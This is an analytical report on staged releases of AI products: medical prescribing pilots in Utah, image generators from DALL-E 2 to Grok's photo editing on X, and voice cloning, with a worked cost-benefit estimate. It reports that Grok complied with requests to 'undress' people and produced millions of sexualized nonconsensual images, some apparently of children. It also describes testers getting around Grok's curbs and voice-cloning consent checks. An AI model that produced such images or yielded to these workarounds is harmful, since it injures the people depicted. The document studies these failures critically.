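If 500 patients went through the acne pilot without a serious adverse event, a true rate as high as 0.6% would still be plausible. This is less worrying for acne treatments because doctors have prescribed them for decades and know their side effects. The pilot has to show only that the AI chooses among them about as well as a doctor would. Assessors of a new kind of product would not have such a record.

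Counting harm in the first stage can also mislead, because doctors stop bad prescriptions before patients get them. If no patients are harmed, that shows only that the AI is safe when two physicians check its work. To predict what will happen when physicians review less, the company has to count the prescriptions they rejected and rate how dangerous each would have been. Doctronic reports disagreements between its AI and physicians this way, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the company rated none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk".

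Errors that someone catches are more common than injuries, so a small stage can measure them better, but 100 cases is still a small sample. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. If the true rate is 96%, the AI has about a 20% chance of missing the 95% target in its first 100 cases. If the true rate is only 90%, it has about a 6% chance of meeting the target.

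Utah set a stricter test for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. The higher threshold makes sense because an error in the second group can reach a patient before a doctor sees it.

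Sampling makes rare errors slower to find just as more people are exposed to them. Suppose the acne app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of which contains a dangerous error, and a physician reviews a random 10%. On average, the sample would include one of these errors every ten months. Nolla says physicians will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which should catch the errors that patients notice.

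These calculations are valid only if early users resemble later ones, and early users usually don't. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would use a tool for fraud. A random sample of 300 people would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them, and vetting lowers that chance further because it is meant to keep them out. A clean record among vetted professionals is therefore almost no evidence of how the public would misuse the tool.

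A company can partly fill the gap by paying testers to attack the product. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, nobody had reported a serious incident, but an outside team that tried to abuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. A company can also add a stage for randomly chosen ordinary applicants before it opens the product to everyone.

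If more people apply than the stage can take, choosing among them at random also helps measure the benefit, because those still waiting become a comparison group. An acne company could compare how many people in each group have clearer skin after three months. It would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, so 500 patients split evenly between the groups would be too few. A company that can't recruit enough people should say that the stage tests safety and leaves the benefit unproven.

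### How staged releases go wrong

Some release stages aren't designed to answer a specific question. OpenAI began a limited preview of its voice cloner, Voice Engine, in 2024 without announcing an end date. An open-ended preview may keep a risky tool from most people, but unless the company has said what it wants to learn, nobody can tell whether the stage has succeeded.

Some staged releases measure harm but leave benefit for later. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about advantages such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages. It had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, after further safety checks. Protecting patients first is reasonable, but some benefit data has to be collected from the start. For example, the state can't show that the AI shortened the wait for a prescription renewal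 without a record of how long patients waited before they used it.

A company or regulator can also leave out people who would have asked better questions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter objecting that the state had approved Doctronic's pilot without consulting it, and recommended suspending the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Among other things, the board worried that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A 12-month pilot that counts only immediate injuries would largely miss this. Nolla, by contrast, worked with the medical board before launching its own pilot.

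Outside deadlines can also arrive before the evidence does. On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI office and a state representative posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Nolla's first stage would probably meet that definition, but its later ones would not. The pilot began on October 5, and its first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so it could not reach the third before December 28, over a month after the draft was posted. The office says the draft can still change, and it had evidence from earlier pilots, but lawmakers should know which results are still missing.

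Such deadlines most often come from rivals. Gan treats a leading developer's head start over its rival as a limit on how long it can delay, and asks whether the developer can stay within that limit while keeping risk below a ceiling. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A company planning a stage faces a simpler version of the problem. If it needs 3,000 users to rule out a 0.1% rate of harm and can recruit 100 a week, the stage takes 30 weeks. If a rival will launch in 20 weeks, the company can recruit faster, measure an outcome that occurs more often than injuries, or accept less certainty.

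If the company cuts a stage short, it should publish the questions it has not answered and choose a form of access it can later restrict. For example, if it has 2,000 users and no incidents by week 20, it could report that a harm rate of about 0.15% remains plausible, open the hosted service to a limited number of new customers each week, and withhold the weights until it has the other 1,000 users.

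## How image generators were released, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 three developers had similar image generators, programs that make pictures from written descriptions, and each handled release differently. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 as a hosted service, at first to only a few people. Google described its system, Imagen, but did not release it. Stability AI, a London startup, published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Three years later Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, added photo editing to the social network X, and its chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualized pictures there in less than two weeks.

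### DALL-E 2's preview

OpenAI first released its DALL·E 2 image generator in April 2022 to a small group of what it called trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* states the hope that the model will help people express themselves creatively. OpenAI said it expanded access slowly to learn what the model could do, adding users as it gained confidence in its safeguards. It filtered written requests and uploaded pictures, and used software and staff to monitor for misuse.

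OpenAI also published a list of risks. The AI Incident Database's *DALL-E 2 Reported for Gender and Racially Biased Outputs* summarizes them as disinformation, explicit images, and gender and racial bias. A press article in the database called the preview an improvement on the release of GPT-3, an earlier language model that OpenAI had let selected companies use commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias.

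OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that early users had made more than 3 million images by May 18, and that the company was about to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. At that rate it would have added between 6,000 and 10,000 people before it opened a larger beta in July. That many people are enough to reveal common faults, but the preview was a poor test of misuse because it began with trusted users.

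During the preview, OpenAI changed how the system handled requests such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were then 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold. It also measures how well OpenAI corrected a fault in the product, not the creative benefit the company had claimed. To measure that benefit, OpenAI could have asked users what they made and what they would have used instead.

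### Imagen and Stable Diffusion

Google's researchers described Imagen in a paper in May 2022 and cited the risk of misuse as a reason for not releasing the model. The paper could help a skilled team build its own version, but it was of little use to an illustrator or an untrained harasser.

Stability AI went much further, publishing the weights of Stable Diffusion on August 22. On August 10, it had announced that about 1,000 researchers would get the model, which more than 10,000 people had already tested through the chat service Discord, according to ActuIA. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* claimed that the model would let billions of people create art within seconds, and said a public release would follow soon.

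Twelve days is very little time for a thousand researchers to study a model and for the company to act on what they find. Stability AI had also announced the next stage before the researchers started. The weights leaked that month, but the leak could have brought publication forward by a few days at most.

Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that the crucial difference between Stable Diffusion and DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home, and the license allowed commercial use. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

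Artists who ran the model themselves gained privacy and control, but most of the benefit that Stability AI claimed didn't depend on publishing the weights. Willison mentions that people could also use Stable Diffusion on the company's website for free at the time. Someone who wanted to make a picture within seconds needed only a browser, and most of the billions of people mentioned in the announcement didn't own a powerful graphics card. To justify publishing the weights, Stability AI would therefore have had to compare the benefit to the smaller group who needed to run or alter the model themselves with the harm from a model it could never recall.

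### How much rivals affected the timing

OpenAI warned in its list of risks that, even if its preview did no direct harm, showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest more in it. Stable Diffusion came out about four months later, but its developers were building on their own earlier research, so its release doesn't confirm the warning.

Stable Diffusion may in turn have led OpenAI to loosen its restrictions on DALL-E 2. In September 2022 OpenAI began letting users edit pictures of real faces, which it had forbidden, and then dropped the waiting list. OpenAI attributed the wider access to what it had learned and to better safeguards. The timing is also consistent with OpenAI losing users to Stable Diffusion, which was free, and the two explanations could both be true.

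A rival's release can be a legitimate reason to relax a restriction. After Stable Diffusion came out on August 22, 2022, DALL-E 2's limits on faces no longer stopped a determined forger, but they still stopped people who weren't willing to install anything. OpenAI would have needed to estimate how many abusers were in the second group. There were probably many, since installing Stable Diffusion took some effort and a good computer.

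Because of the same release, Google prevented less harm by withholding Imagen, and people lost less benefit. Google still avoided adding a second set of weights to those already in circulation.

### Grok Imagine before December 2025

xAI's image and video tool, Grok Imagine, offered sexual content from 2025. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* describes its "spicy mode" as generating explicit content. On August 15, 2025, fifteen groups asked officials to investigate the tool. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) recalls that Grok Imagine was then part of a separate app, which made it somewhat harder to use photographs of real people. xAI was therefore already running a narrower version of what it later added to X.

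The fullest account of the company's internal history is the Washington Post article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters relied on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and with people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers.

According to these sources, starting in the spring of 2025 Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular. In meetings he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to the chatbot. xAI had earlier told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's work, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. A person who worked on the image generator said that by the summer, reviewers were allowed to label AI-made nudes. This person often saw requests to "undress"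 someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X's filters mainly caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known images, which a newly edited picture wouldn't match. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Three senior employees responsible for safety and the model's behavior announced in early December that they were leaving.

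The parts of this account that rest on documents or several people are fairly well supported, but the 90% figure is one person's estimate. The size of the safety team is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that team dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons, while a few senior leaders shared responsibility for handling other harms. Former employees can describe the warnings they gave, but they may not know how the company's leaders weighed them.

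Musk, xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions. Musk said publicly in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that if someone tricks it, the company fixes the problem immediately.

### Photo editing on X

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. A user could reply to a stranger's post, tag Grok's account and describe the change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Other "undressing" apps already existed, but they required an abuser to find a photograph, upload it and then find an audience, while X supplied the photographs, the editor and the audience in one place. Company filings put the monthly users of X and Grok at about 550 million, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations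 Grok made child sex abuse images*.

Requests multiplied on December 31, after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days after the post, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times, which published the article, and the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate separately estimated how many were sexual.

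| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Total images | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted January 1 to 7 | A random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content, and people checked a selection | AI-assisted sorting, which counted underwear, swimwear and sexual poses |
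| Sexualized images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, all of women | 65%, or about 3 million, of men, women and children |
| Sexualized images of children | No separate estimate | 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 in total |

The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The Times deliberately made a cautious estimate and counted only pictures of women. The nonprofit included men and children, and its definition covered an ordinary bikini.

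The figure for children is the most serious, but it is also the least precise because it comes from 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the true total for the eleven days anywhere from about 19,000, which would still be terrible, to 28,000. Mistakes about who looks like a child add further uncertainty.

Neither method could determine whether the people in the pictures had agreed. Some users, like Musk, were joking about themselves. But Conger and colleagues found many altered pictures of musicians, actresses and apparently ordinary users, and some of the women protested publicly. The number of nonconsensual images is therefore uncertain but almost certainly very large.

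The marginal risk was large even compared with existing deepfake sites. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people. Videos and still pictures aren't directly comparable, but Grok's output was many times larger. Older tools also remained available. A mother in Pennsylvania told Silverman that a classmate had allegedly used a different app to make sexualized videos of her daughter and four other girls. Someone like that classmate might have managed without Grok, but a person who used Grok by replying to a stranger's picture on X might never have looked for such an app.

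### A paywall, then a block

X first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, on January 9, 2026 according to The Independent and January 8 according to Conger and colleagues. The number of images fell significantly. But a paywall limits how many people can use a feature without changing what it does. If abusers are as willing to pay as everyone else, it removes the same share of harmful and harmless use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1, no better than a complete ban. Critics also accused the company of charging for abuse.

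On January 14, X announced a much more targeted restriction, under which Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By the nonprofit's figures, about 1.6 million of the 4.6 million images were not sexualized, which suggests how much legitimate use such a restriction could leave untouched. If a filter stopped 80% of the sexualized images and wrongly blocked 5% of the others, its ratio would be 16. These rates are invented, but a filter could perform considerably worse and still be far better targeted than the paywall.

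The restriction did not stop Grok's account from producing pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's separate app and on its website. X had also promised that it would block such images where they are illegal and that xAI would do the same in the app, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that the app still let Americans make them. Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow nudity only of imaginary adults.

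Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026) describes a test of the chatbot by nine Reuters journalists. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results.

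| Test | Requests | Sexualized images produced |
|---|---|---|
| January 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| January 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

With so few requests, chance could explain the improvement between the tests. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture would be used to degrade them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so a mainstream chatbot could decline them. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the results don't show how Grok would have handled those requests. xAI replied to Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies".

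In November the company gave a fuller answer, in a statement that Silverman quotes. It said abusers had broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened them. It now checks every request before making a picture and every picture afterwards. The reporters made their requests openly, so deliberate circumvention can't explain the pictures they got, though some people surely did try to trick Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

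### Findings by regulators and courts

In January, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, began investigating whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information in Grok deepfakes (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*). On June 11, he found that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

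The British regulator, Ofcom, has not yet decided its case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that Ofcom narrowed the investigation in October to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the law limits the investigation to how X handled the spread of sexual deepfakes, which leaves out xAI, the company that built the tool. A regulator with powers over only the platform can't fully review the decision to release the capability.

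The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, the week the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under EU law assessed Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because Grok was part of X's service or closely connected to it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this argument.

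In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies on November 23, after Baltimore filed a similar complaint in March. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI by then and is a defendant in both state cases. The states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that they tested too little before release. No court has ruled on these claims. Oregon points out that xAI and X together sent 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national tip line in January, up from 116,850 in December. The 88% increase is consistent with Oregon's account, but companies also send more reports when they search more thoroughly.

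Other cases concern who can demand a fix. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reported that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to order permanent safeguards. xAI is also challenging a Minnesota law that lets the state fine companies whose tools make nude images of real people. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported in September that a judge had declined to suspend the law. A month later, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that xAI had blocked it, so the law's current status is unclear.

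### Judging the four decisions

An assessor can put the same three questions to each decision.

| Decision | Did the developer state a benefit to the public? | Could it separate the risky feature? | Did it compare options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, hosted in stages | Yes, creative expression | Largely, with limits on faces and public figures | It explained why it began with limited access |
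| Imagen, withheld | It offered the public no product | Probably, in a hosted service | It gave a reason for withholding, but its comparison is unknown |
| Stable Diffusion, open weights | Yes, art for billions of people | In the hosted version, but not reliably in published weights | It ran a hosted version too, but had announced publication before the researchers' stage |
| Photo editing on X | Executives mostly pointed to growing use | Yes, at least in part | The public evidence suggests not |

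Photo editing on X does worst, most clearly on the second question. X announced its block on revealing clothing 16 days after the feature appeared. The company could evidently have tried a similar block before launch, or kept photo editing in the separate app until it had done so. Either option would have preserved most of the harmless uses.

The benefit is harder to judge because the executives talked mainly about popularity. X's head of product announced record engagement in early January, and Musk celebrated Grok's rise in the app stores. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures showing that Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Some of that growth probably came from publicity about the scandal. Downloads also measure the company's gain rather than how much users benefited from being able to undress strangers. xAI's stated mission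 is to speed up scientific discovery, but using that to defend the feature would be a bundled claim unless the company showed that income from the feature paid for science.

The third question has the weakest evidence. For the 2022 releases, it consists mainly of the companies' public announcements, which rarely mention rejected options or commercial pressure. For Grok, it includes warnings that former employees remember and risk reports that omit the chatbot. Both suggest that nobody compared the options carefully, but a private comparison could still exist, and the lawsuits may reveal it. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations. Their lawyers will probably ask for the company's internal records.

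## How voice cloning was released, with a worked estimate

OpenAI built its voice cloner, Voice Engine, in late 2022, but didn't offer copied voices to more than a few partners until about three years later. In the meantime, it used the same model to sell speech in the voices of paid actors. A hosted service can easily offer natural speech without letting users copy a particular person's voice, so an assessor can ask what copying adds beyond natural speech.

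### Voice Engine from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned how different people speak by training on recordings paired with transcripts. To copy a voice, it needs 15 seconds of speech and the matching text. It then starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result resembles how that speaker would say a new piece of text. The model doesn't have to be retrained for each speaker, so copying a stranger takes no more work than copying a willing customer.

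| Date | What OpenAI offered | Whose voices |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Spoken conversation in ChatGPT | Professional actors |
| November 2023 | An API that reads text aloud | Six preset voices, also from actors |
| March 2024 | A preview of cloning for a small group of partners | People who had given explicit consent |
| December 2025 | Broader access to "Custom Voices" for eligible customers | People who record their consent |
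| By late 2026 | New voices made from a written description, for all API customers | Nobody in particular |

OpenAI announced the cloning preview in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) and said it would "not widely release this technology at this time". Partners had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI marked the audio with a hidden watermark and monitored how partners used the model. It also said that any widely released voice-cloning service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should refuse to create voices that are too similar to those of prominent people.

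The announcement gave five examples of good uses, but only two of them clearly depend on copying somebody.

| Claimed use | Partner | Does it need a copy of one person's voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading help for children | Age of Learning | No, a wider choice of voices would do |
| Translating videos in the speaker's own voice | HeyGen | Yes |
| Feedback for community health workers in Kenya and elsewhere | Dimagi | No, it needs languages such as Swahili |
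| Distinctive voices for people who can't speak | Livox | Usually not, since a newly invented voice can be distinctive too |
| Restoring a patient's lost voice | Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island | Yes |

The patient was Lexi Bogan, who lost her fluent speech because of a tumor near her brain stem. Her doctors cloned her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had contacted the doctors while looking for promising medical applications. Her benefit is still real, but a company that looks for a moving example will probably find one, and a single example is weak evidence of how many other people need the product.

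OpenAI kept developers to preset voices for another year. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles* reported in March 2025 that developers still couldn't clone a voice, although the company planned to allow custom voices. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access, but the stated benefit had changed. Custom Voices would help organizations "connect with customers in their unique brand voice", for example in customer support. The post doesn't mention patients or say what OpenAI had learned from the preview. A company can get a brand voice by hiring an actor or inventing a voice, so an assessor in 2025 could not simply have reused the benefits claimed in 2024.

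According to its current developer guide, OpenAI limits voices made from recordings to eligible customers, who must apply through its sales team. The speaker reads a fixed consent sentence aloud in one of 16 languages, and the request fails if they depart from the script. The customer then uploads a sample of up to 60 seconds, and the voice in it must match the consent recording. An organization can create at most 20 voices this way. The consent and matching checks provide the first safeguard OpenAI asked for in 2024. The guide doesn't mention a list of blocked voices, though OpenAI may have one.

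A patient who has lost clear speech can't read the consent sentence in a voice that matches an old recording. OpenAI would therefore probably turn away a new patient in Bogan's position, unless it makes exceptions that the guide doesn't describe.

### Companies that withheld cloning and companies that sold it

Two larger companies were more cautious than OpenAI. Meta announced a speech model called Voicebox in June 2023 and published a research paper, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. In 2024 Microsoft described VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, with no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. Its researchers suggested that such a model could give speech to people with ALS, the disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles, but no patient could use VALL-E 2 for that.

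Meanwhile, the startup ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning to the public since 2023. When OpenAI decided to hold back in March 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that several startups already sold the technology. New Hampshire was by then investigating robocalls that had imitated President Joe Biden's voice and reached thousands of voters just before the presidential primary.

So the public could buy voice cloning from small companies while the large ones withheld theirs. Patients, video makers and scammers all got a useful tool years earlier than they would have under Meta's or Microsoft's approach. Neither Meta nor Microsoft published an estimate of what its entry would have added to that market.

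### How good the safeguards were

In 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, tried six voice cloning services using existing audio of an employee. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the companies had not taken basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. According to IT Brew (2025), these four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration.

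Resemble AI asked for speech recorded live, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript did best because it required a specific spoken consent statement. The easiest way to fake that statement is to clone the person's voice with a different service and use the clone to generate it.

OpenAI now relies on the same kind of statement, so its safeguard depends partly on how well the least protected cloning tool on the market prevents forgery. The check on who may become a customer matters more than the recording, because a forger who can fake a consent sentence for $19 still has to persuade OpenAI's sales team that they run a legitimate business.

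The test was small, and the researchers relied partly on what companies reported about themselves. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that some companies didn't respond. The test looked mainly at consent, but a service can have other defenses. Biometric Update reports that ElevenLabs also screens customers and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. Blocking those voices would help politicians more than private individuals.

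One of the four, Speechify, had changed little by mid-2026, according to a consumer group that wants regulators to act against it. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, reports that Speechify shows users a script to read before it clones their voices. Testers found that they could say anything instead, or skip the step by uploading a file. They cloned Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall. The cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, billed annually. No regulator has ruled on the complaint, but anyone with an account can easily check its main finding.

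### What the fraud figures cover

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The loss figure is far too large to use for voice cloning alone, though it is the one a critic of voice cloning is most likely to quote. About $632 million of it was investment fraud, in which criminals may use fake videos, chatbots or invented websites as well as voices.

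The usual fear about voice cloning is the distress scam, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams. Other victims reported losing $30.3 million to AI-related business email fraud, where a fake call from the boss sometimes backs up a fake message, and $19 million to AI-related romance and confidence scams.

These figures are surely too low. The FBI counted a case as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, and a grandmother who thinks she spoke to her grandson has no reason to mention it. Many victims also never report the fraud to anyone. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies reported losses by 7.1 because a 2017 national survey found that only about 14% of fraud victims went to law enforcement. It also mentions studies that imply multipliers of 20 to 25.

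Even a multiplier of 7.1 may be too high for dollar losses, since people who lose $50,000 are probably more likely to call the police than people who lose $50. But it doesn't account for victims who reported the fraud and never suspected AI, which makes the estimate too low. Nobody knows which error is larger.

The estimate also shouldn't use the $3.5 billion that the FTC says people lost to imposters of every kind in 2025, because most of those scammers could have succeeded with a text message or their own voice.

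These totals leave out some of the harm. Nobody lost money to the New Hampshire robocalls or to the impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes as a possible threat to national security.

### Three options for one company

Suppose a company like OpenAI has a good voice model and already sells preset voices. It is considering whether to offer cloning in the United States, where several rivals sell it openly. It has three options:

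- Preset voices only, which adds no benefit or harm and serves as the baseline.
- Vetted cloning, for approved customers such as hospitals and makers of speech devices, with consent recorded in the speaker's own voice.
- Open cloning, for anyone who ticks a box.

The estimate below covers one benefit, restoring a patient's voice, and one harm, stolen money. Many of its inputs are guesses, which the table marks as "assumed".

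### How many patients could gain

ALS is the best-documented cause of speech loss. *Communication Support for People with ALS* cites a Nebraska database in which about 95% of patients became unable to speak before they died, and a report that 96% accepted a communication device when clinicians recommended one in time. If doctors diagnose about 5,000 Americans with ALS each year, a round number assumed here, then

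5,000 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 4,560

of them will come to use a device that speaks for them. Adding roughly 3,000 people with throat cancer, brain tumors and other conditions gives about 7,500 a year.

All of these patients can already speak through a preset voice, so cloning only lets them replace a stranger's voice with their own. That can matter a great deal. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* describes speech as a powerful medium of identity that conveys humor and background as well as words. But it also reports patients' complaints about how long it takes to spell out a message, and voice cloning doesn't speed up typing.

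The next step is to consider the tools patients already have, separately for those who can still record a clear voice sample and those who cannot.

Those who can are fairly well served. A Scottish company, CereProc, made a voice for the film critic Roger Ebert as early as 2010, as *Making my voice and owning its future* recounts, though it had hours of his broadcast recordings. Apple's Personal Voice can now make a copy on an iPhone. The copy stays on the owner's device and, according to Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on Mac*, works with communication apps the owner allows. Since the iOS 26 update, Personal Voice has required only ten recorded phrases and less than a minute, according to 9to5Mac.

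Personal Voice doesn't work for everyone. According to iDownloadBlog's *How to clone your voice on iPhone, iPad, and Mac*, it supports only English, Mandarin and Spanish and doesn't run on older phones such as the iPhone 11. Users in the forum thread *interesting observation with personal voice if non-ai enabled phone is used* report that some newer phones still require 150 recorded phrases, which is a lot for somebody who tires when speaking. The estimate assumes that Personal Voice and similar tools already serve 90% of the patients who can record.

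For the others, Personal Voice is nearly useless, because it copies the voice they have now. In *Banking on My Voice*, a person with motor neurone disease (ALS) describes recording 50 phrases with a different tool after almost ten years of decline. The copy was slow and blurred too, and hearing it "only deepened my sense of loss." A tool that accepts an old video could have given a better result.

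This group may be large. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System* cites a study by Repova and colleagues of 61 patients who were about to lose their larynx. The researchers judged 31 of them unsuitable for recording because their voices were already poor or they couldn't cooperate well enough. Only 18 of the remaining 30 were willing and able to finish. About half the patients were unsuitable, but throat cancer damages the voice early, so the share is probably lower among patients in general. The estimate uses 30%.

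These patients can already use the open cloners, which accept any uploaded file. Clinicians can also clone voices themselves. In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, a team used a single workstation with no internet connection to clone patients' voices before tongue surgery. Those patients could still speak, but a similar system might work from an old recording. The estimate assumes that such tools already serve 60% of the patients who can't record.

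The number left for the new product is then

7,500 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 1,425 a year.

Accounting for existing tools reduces the original estimate of 7,500 patients by 81%, to 1,425. Most of the remaining patients (900) can no longer record their voices.

The best available clue to what each voice is worth is what one patient pays for hers. eWeek's *AI Tech Gives Cancer Patient Her Voice Back* describes a woman who pays $99 a month, or about $2,400 over two years, for an AI copy of her voice because her insurance doesn't cover it. She pays this even though a generic voice would cost much less, so her own voice must be worth at least that much to her. She may value it more than most patients do, but others might value it just as highly and be unable to pay. The central estimate is $10,000 for two years of use, with a 50% chance that a patient who has access gets a good result and keeps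 using it.

### How much fraud each option adds

The central estimate of existing fraud adds $10 million to the $5 million in distress scams, assuming that about a third of the business email losses involved a cloned voice. Multiplying the total by 7.1 gives $107 million a year.

Criminals can already clone a voice cheaply, which suggests that one more open service would add very little. But a well-known company's cloner could attract people who had never looked for one, as X's photo editor probably did, and it might also sound better. The estimate uses a rise of 10% for open cloning. For vetted cloning it uses 0.2%, to allow for stolen accounts and dishonest employees.

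| Input | Low | Central | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients a year who would use a synthetic voice | 5,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 | ALS rates sourced, patient numbers assumed |
| Share who can't record a clear sample | 10% | 30% | 50% | High figure sourced, others assumed |
| Already served, among patients who can record | 70% | 90% | 97% | Assumed |
| Already served, among patients who can't | 30% | 60% | 90% | Assumed |
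| Chance of a good result that the patient keeps using | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Value of the voice over two years | $2,400 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Low figure from a price, others assumed |
| Share of patients that vetted customers reach | 40% | 70% | 90% | Assumed |
| Existing fraud with cloned voices, per year | $36m | $107m | $1.2bn | Reports and multipliers sourced, voice's share assumed |
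| Rise in fraud from open cloning | 1% | 10% | 30% | Assumed |
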